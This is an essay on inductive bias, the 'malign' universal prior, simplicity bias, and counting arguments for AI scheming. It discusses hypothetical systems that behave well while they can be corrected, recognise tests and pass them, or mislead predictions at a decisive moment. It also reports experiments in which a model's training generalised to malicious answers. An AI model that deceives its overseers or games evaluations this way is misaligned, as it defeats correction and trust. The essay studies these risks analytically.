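If training data determine the prior, whoever selects the data supplies much of the inductive bias. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, use this to argue against treating ordinary language models as universal predictors. Suppose a collection of web pages contains 99 advertisements for every textbook page, and engineers keep all the textbook pages but only one advertisement in 99. Textbook pages then rise from 1% to 50% of the data. A network trained by log loss will fit either mix, and the loss favours neither. More computing power brings the network closer to the chosen mix without making short programs more probable.

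This objection is correct, and it follows from the same rule that makes training on random programs work. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments, the preference for short programs came from the program generator, as they intended. They also point out that human text suits the tasks people care about better than random programs do, because people wrote it. The objection applies to Wan and Mei's stronger claim, from 2025, that minimising loss on ordinary text approximates Solomonoff's prior.

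Wan and Mei show how to turn a trained language model into a family of programs that reproduce a text. A better model gives shorter programs, which raises a lower bound on the text's universal probability. Zenil and colleagues accept this construction but argue that the rising bound need not come close to the true probability, since other programs may account for most of that probability. Wan and Mei's later version assumes that the bound is close to the true probability.

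Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 language models with up to 35 billion parameters on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared each model with a simple counting rule, of the kind that context tree weighting uses in its leaves. A mixture that gives this rule a weight of 0.1 can lose at most log₂ 10 (3.32) bits more than the rule. After 24 symbols, every model had exceeded that limit on its worst sequence. On these sequences, the best model had lost 4.5 bits more than the rule, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

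The limit of 3.32 bits is a demanding standard, because there is no reason to expect a model trained on human text to give a rule for meaningless digits a weight of 0.1. A mixture that gave the rule a weight of 2⁻³⁶ could fall 36 bits behind before levelling off. Longer sequences give better evidence, and over 256 symbols the three models closest to the limit levelled off 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture would, while three others kept falling further behind. But 256 symbols are too few to show that these others would never level off.

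Another of their experiments raises doubts about the value of weighting by program length. The researchers gave predictors the first 16 bits of each of 48 sequences to continue. An equally weighted mixture of all the rules that fitted those bits was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 65.4% for a mixture that favoured short programs. A small transformer trained only on the 16 bits scored 54.4%. Having the right rules available mattered more than preferring short ones, probably because the researchers had drawn the test sequences equally from four families of rules, regardless of the rules' length.

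With self-play, the system does some of the selection that people would otherwise do. Zenil and colleagues warn that training a model only to imitate its own output doesn't reward improvement, since a perfect copy already has the lowest possible loss. Cowsik and colleagues' learner instead predicts the output of programs that a separate machine has run, and it got better at predicting real data it had never trained on. People still chose the programming language, the reward and the data for tuning.

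What a network learns depends on its architecture as well as its training data. Zenil and colleagues allow that the architecture limits which distributions a network can fit, and Grau-Moya and colleagues' results suggest that it also affects how a network predicts beyond its training data. The latter trained transformers and LSTMs on the same sequences, and the two predicted almost equally well up to the 256th symbol of the tree sources. Beyond that point the networks had no training data to guide them, and only the LSTMs continued to predict well.

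## When the simplest hypothesis is not the intended one

When two rules agree on every training example, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. A learner biased towards simplicity will learn the simpler rule, even if the designers intended the other.

Researchers have raised this problem for image classifiers, the universal prior, and the goals of advanced AI systems. The experimental evidence is much better for classifiers than for the other two.

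### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that gives the right answer on the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, a network can find the cows by detecting grass.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) uses datasets in which the simplicity of each feature is known. In one dataset, each example is a list of numbers that belongs to one of two classes. A single threshold on one of the numbers separates the classes. Each of the other numbers also determines the class, but the classes alternate over five bands of its values, so a rule that uses it needs four thresholds.

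The researchers trained networks on these lists, then scrambled some of the numbers in the test examples so that those numbers no longer carried information about the class. When they scrambled the simple number, the networks did no better than chance, even though every complicated number still gave the answer. The networks still ranked the examples perfectly when all the complicated numbers were scrambled instead. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and adding further complicated numbers made no difference. A network that used every number would be harder to mislead, since the others could outweigh an error in one.

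A preference for short programs wouldn't by itself produce such extreme behaviour. Suppose a five-band rule takes 5 bits more than the single threshold, so a Bayesian mixture gives it 1/32 of the simple rule's weight. With 32 complicated features, their rules together weigh as much as the simple one, and the mixture gives both answers equal weight whenever the simple feature contradicts the others. The networks, however, ignored the complicated features completely. The order of learning probably explains part of this. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions first, as *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) recounts, and once a simple feature has brought the training loss close to zero, the remaining gradient is usually too small to teach the network much else.

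In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) wanted a definition of simplicity bias that also works for data that isn't built by hand. They say a network has simplicity bias if its output effectively depends on only a few directions in the space of inputs. They proved that if a single straight cut separates the classes, a very wide network with one hidden layer relies mainly on the direction of that cut, however many richer features are available. They also trained further networks on what the earlier ones had ignored, and the combination was more robust to noise.

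Simplicity bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* reports that, even with balanced data, a network can do worse on one group of examples than on another only because the first group is more complex for it to learn.

Designers usually correct a shortcut by adding data that contradict it, such as photographs of cows on beaches, but they can do this only for the shortcuts they have thought of.

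### Reasoners inside the universal prior

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior has a much stranger version of this problem. He called the prior "malign", meaning that some of its predictions may serve the aims of someone other than the user. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the fullest account. Imagine that someone has a device that computes M exactly, and uses it to predict what a camera will record after an important decision. The argument then goes as follows:

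1. M takes no account of running time, so a short program can simulate a whole world for as long as it likes. Conway's Game of Life already has rules rich enough to support computers.
2. In some of these worlds, beings evolve that can reason and have preferences.
3. Some of them discover that their own world is a short program. They realise that what they do affects the predictions of anyone, in any world, who uses M, and some want to exploit this.
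4. They work out which part of their world such a program would probably print. There they write a copy of the data the user has already seen, followed by a continuation that will lead the user to act as they wish.
5. If their program is shorter than the one the user intended, most of M's weight is on their continuation.

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly for years and then mislead without containing an instruction to switch. The program specifies only the physics and starting state of a world, and that world's inhabitants decide when to switch. This is Xu's reply to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that simply predicts correctly, because it has to include the timing of the switch.

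### How many bits it takes to find the camera

The intended hypothesis is that the data come from a camera in our universe. A program for it has to specify where the camera is as well as the physics. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes a way of setting out the comparison, which in simplified form is

intended program: laws of physics + starting state + location of the camera

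rival program: laws of physics + another starting state + location of the manipulators' output

Xu guesses that the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading the output might together take 16 bytes, or 128 bits. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. Nobody has tried to build these things, and the figure for the starting pattern seems especially optimistic.

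The manipulators' main advantage is that they can ignore most of the places a camera could be, while the intended program has to pick this camera out of everything in the universe. The manipulators care only about predictions that affect important decisions and are made with a version of M that gives their own world a high weight. Xu suggests that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Considering only those universes saves the manipulators 20 to 30 bits, and considering only important decisions saves another 10. Together, these savings multiply their weight by between a billion and a trillion.

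With assumed figures, the comparison might look like this:

| Bits needed for | Intended program | Manipulators, M rarely used | Manipulators, M used everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| The place where the manipulators write | none | 60 | 60 |
| Picking out this data | 300 | 100 | 290 |
| Total | 700 | 560 | 750 |

The manipulators have 2¹⁴⁰ times the weight of the intended program in the middle column, while the intended program has 2⁵⁰ times theirs in the last. The argument depends entirely on such differences, which vary with the reference machine, and nobody knows even which side they favor. Still, the table suggests, oddly, that M is most dangerous to the first person who uses it for a momentous decision, because that decision is the easiest to pick out.

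### Objections to the argument

Wyeth used to think the argument was wrong. M's reasoning seemed correct to him, so if M gave a high probability to being in a simulation, perhaps its user should too. He changed his mind because M's prior doesn't reflect the fact that any predictor is part of a world. Data could come from many places, such as the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The sensors of a reasoning machine are an unusual choice among them, so the intended program needs extra bits to specify them. People already know that whoever makes predictions is a reasoner of some sort. The program containing the manipulators needs almost no extra bits for this information, since the manipulators are only interested in decision-makers.

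He still lists many conditions that must hold for the manipulators to succeed. Their world must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have a lot of spare computing power. Its inhabitants must care about influencing worlds they can never visit. They may also have to coordinate with rival manipulators in other worlds. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

Premise 4 looks weakest. The inhabitants of a simulated world can't tell which part of it the program prints, or whether it prints anything. Xu answers that they could write to many likely places at once, starting with those that are simplest to describe. That may be enough, because the intended program also has to locate a camera, whose position isn't simple to describe either. But a guess that is right one time in a million still adds about 20 bits to the manipulators' total.

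The manipulators also can't exactly simulate a world in which people consult M, because M is uncomputable. They could simulate that world up to the first time anyone consults M, or prepare for each possible answer, which takes one extra bit per binary digit of the answer. Every other program in the mixture would need those bits too. nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, writes that the argument never made sense to him.

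M's error bound limits how many errors manipulators can cause, but not when those errors happen. If the true data are deterministic and the intended program has 700 bits, M makes at most 700 errors, however many manipulators it contains. Manipulators could predict perfectly for years and then use a single error on the decision they care about. In the comments on Wyeth's essay, one side relies on this bound, and the other replies that it doesn't protect against manipulators who can wait. The second side seems right if one bad decision can be irreversible.

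A user could also make the attack harder. Xu suggests choosing the reference machine at random, using historical details that would take a lot of computation to simulate, so that no civilisation could tell in advance which version of M to target. The manipulators would also have no reason to try if everyone who understood the argument refused to use M.

### The same argument without Solomonoff

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the universal prior has mostly been a distraction. He imagines a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity asks it whether the president will be satisfied in ten years if humanity goes to war with some aliens, or if it gives in to their demands. The oracle reasons that simulations of such a crucial moment may far outnumber the real one, so it predicts what the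 most likely simulators would show it. If those simulators prefer the aliens' values, the oracle will predict that the president will be satisfied after a surrender.

In his view, the mistake was to ask for probabilities when the decision depended on expected values. Suppose the oracle assigns a 99% probability to being in a simulation, and the decision matters a million times as much if it isn't. Weighted by probability, the stakes are 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 in the real case and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 in the simulated case. People should therefore act almost entirely on what would happen in the real case, even though the oracle's answer is almost all about the simulated one.

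This version is easier to follow and doesn't require anyone to compute M, but it does require an oracle that takes simulation arguments seriously enough to change its answers. In a discussion below Xu's essay, one commenter doubts that human-like reasoners would ever act on such an abstract argument against a vivid, concrete goal, and suggests building systems that stop when their motives conflict. Someone replied that a system that stops at every small conflict will always be stopped, and that tolerating any conflict leaves room for the manipulators.

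Matolcsi and Wyeth both doubt that this matters much in the real world, at least for now. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of ten essays on the forum LessWrong, includes one by Charlie Steiner, who grants in the title that the prior is malign but adds, "It's not a big deal." The simplest reason to agree is that nobody has a device that computes M.

### Would a speed prior help?

A speed prior makes programs that simulate civilisations much less likely. Suppose such a program must run for 2²⁰⁰ steps before manipulators emerge and carry out their plan. Under Filan and colleagues' speed prior, it loses 200 bits for its running time. A direct model of the camera's surroundings that runs in 2⁴⁰ steps loses only 40 bits, so it can be 160 bits longer than the simulation and still have the same weight.

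The same penalty also applies to the intended program if that program simulates our universe from the beginning. Another of Wyeth's commenters points out that time limits will usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, which leaves the learner with fast approximations. This isn't necessarily a serious problem, since most of science consists of approximations, but "the intended hypothesis" no longer means a literal description of the source.

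A speed prior doesn't guarantee good intentions either. Xu reports an argument by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, that a fast program can contain an inefficient one. Suppose the quickest way to classify some images is to search for a neural network and then run it. Finding an especially efficient network might take more time than running it would save, so the fastest program overall would use a less efficient network, whose extra computation could serve some other goal. A speed prior therefore helps against simulated worlds but does little about a fast predictor that has its own aims.

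### What carries over to trained networks

Most of the original story does not carry over to trained networks. A network does far too little computation per prediction to evolve a civilisation, and gradient descent can't select a program that the network can't run. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* says that the problem also arises for sufficiently large convolutional networks, but it means networks large enough to simulate something like the Game of Life, which no practical image classifier does.

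A more modest worry remains. A reasoner that predicts well in order to get something it wants fits the training data just as well as a mechanism that only predicts. If reasoners are a compact way of predicting, a learner that favours compact solutions might find one. According to Xu, Christiano applied roughly this argument to the implicit prior of neural networks. In a review published with Xu's essay, the reviewer goes further and expects the whole problem to affect any sufficiently powerful system that favours simple explanations and uses hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. The reviewer supports this with an informal story and leaves the formal analysis for later, so it is a conjecture about systems much more capable than the networks whose priors researchers have measured.

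### Counting goals

Suppose training rewards an AI system for being helpful, and the system becomes good at planning. Wanting to be helpful would earn the reward, but so would wanting power later on, if the system realises that it has to behave well while people can still change it. In a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith calls this possibility scheming and puts its probability at about 25% for goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme and are trained by standard methods.

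One reason to expect scheming is a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form as the claim that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a motive to behave well in training, but few goals are the ones the designers intended.

Hubinger has made a related argument from simplicity. Human values are complicated, so a system that directly shares them must have a complicated goal, whereas a schemer could have a very simple goal and work out how to behave from its knowledge of the training process. The difference in complexity is smaller than it looks, because a capable system has to represent human values anyway to predict people, and pointing to something it already represents may take only a few bits.

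Both arguments are about the same quantity. Let N be the number of unintended goals that fit the training data, and let r be their average prior weight divided by the weight of the intended goal. Then

odds of an unintended goal = N × r

If there are a million unintended goals, each with the same weight as the intended one, the odds are a million to one against the intended goal. If each has only 2⁻³⁰ of the intended goal's weight, the odds are about a thousand to one in its favor. The counting argument gives a reason to think there are many unintended goals, but it doesn't address their weight relative to the intended one.

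Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that every large network will overfit, since vastly more functions fit a training set and fail on new inputs than fit it and succeed. Most large networks don't overfit, and Mingard and colleagues' small networks also generalised well when the target was simple. Belrose and Pope conclude that treating all goals as equally likely is as unjustified as treating all functions that way. They also doubt that networks have goals, separate from their behaviour, that could be counted.

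This defeats the argument in its strict form, which gives each goal the same weight, like the uniform prior in the no-free-lunch theorems. Defenders have several replies. Hubinger argues that we should count programs or parameter settings, not functions. Counting that way correctly predicts that networks generalise, because simple functions take up more of the space, and he thinks it still gives schemers a lot of weight. This argument is better, but it is now a claim about r, which no one has measured for goals.

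Carlsmith relies on a vaguer version, in which the large number of possible schemers is a reason to take them seriously but doesn't give exact odds. He adds that his report also considers arguments that depend on the path training takes, which Belrose and Pope's objection doesn't address. Another reply is that networks avoid overfitting only because engineers spent years learning how to prevent it, and that nobody has done the same for scheming. This reply is less convincing, because the networks that could memorise random labels also generalised from true labels without the usual precautions.

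A large N with an unknown r is compatible with almost any probability of scheming. The counting argument therefore doesn't support a high estimate, but that isn't evidence that scheming is unlikely.

### Evidence about which goals training selects

A few experiments bear on r, though none involves a schemer. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned a shortcut in what it pursues rather than in what it recognises. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the agent run past it less often.

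In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave malicious answers to some unrelated questions. It didn't when the training requests explained that the flawed code was for a security class. "Write insecure code" and "be malicious" both fit the original examples, and the model moved partly towards the broader one. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues later found that a model could learn the narrow behaviour alone if an extra penalty kept its other answers unchanged, but that the broad behaviour fitted the training data with smaller changes to the parameters.

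That last comparison comes close to measuring r for two dispositions in one kind of model. The broad disposition was probably easy to reach because the model had already learned from human writing what malicious characters are like. Simplicity here depends on what the network has already learned, much as Ebtekar and colleagues' vantage point suggests. The comparison does not support the idea that training picks goals evenly from some huge space.

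Better evidence would come from an experiment like Mingard and colleagues', but with goals in place of functions. Researchers could train thousands of networks in a world where several goals earn the same reward, then test them where those goals lead to different behavior and count how many networks pursue each. They could vary the length of a goal's description, its time horizon and the size of the network. It would be especially useful to measure how many examples that distinguish two goals are needed to reverse a preference between them, because that gives an estimate of r in bits. If long-term goals with no connection to the task almost never appeared, and became no more common in larger networks, the case for expecting scheming would be much weaker.

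Counting behaviour in this way works only while the networks can't recognise the test. A schemer that recognised it would pursue the intended goal until the experiment ended, and the researchers would record a success. With such systems, the researchers would need to identify the goal from the network's internal activity, using methods they had first checked on networks they had deliberately given known goals.
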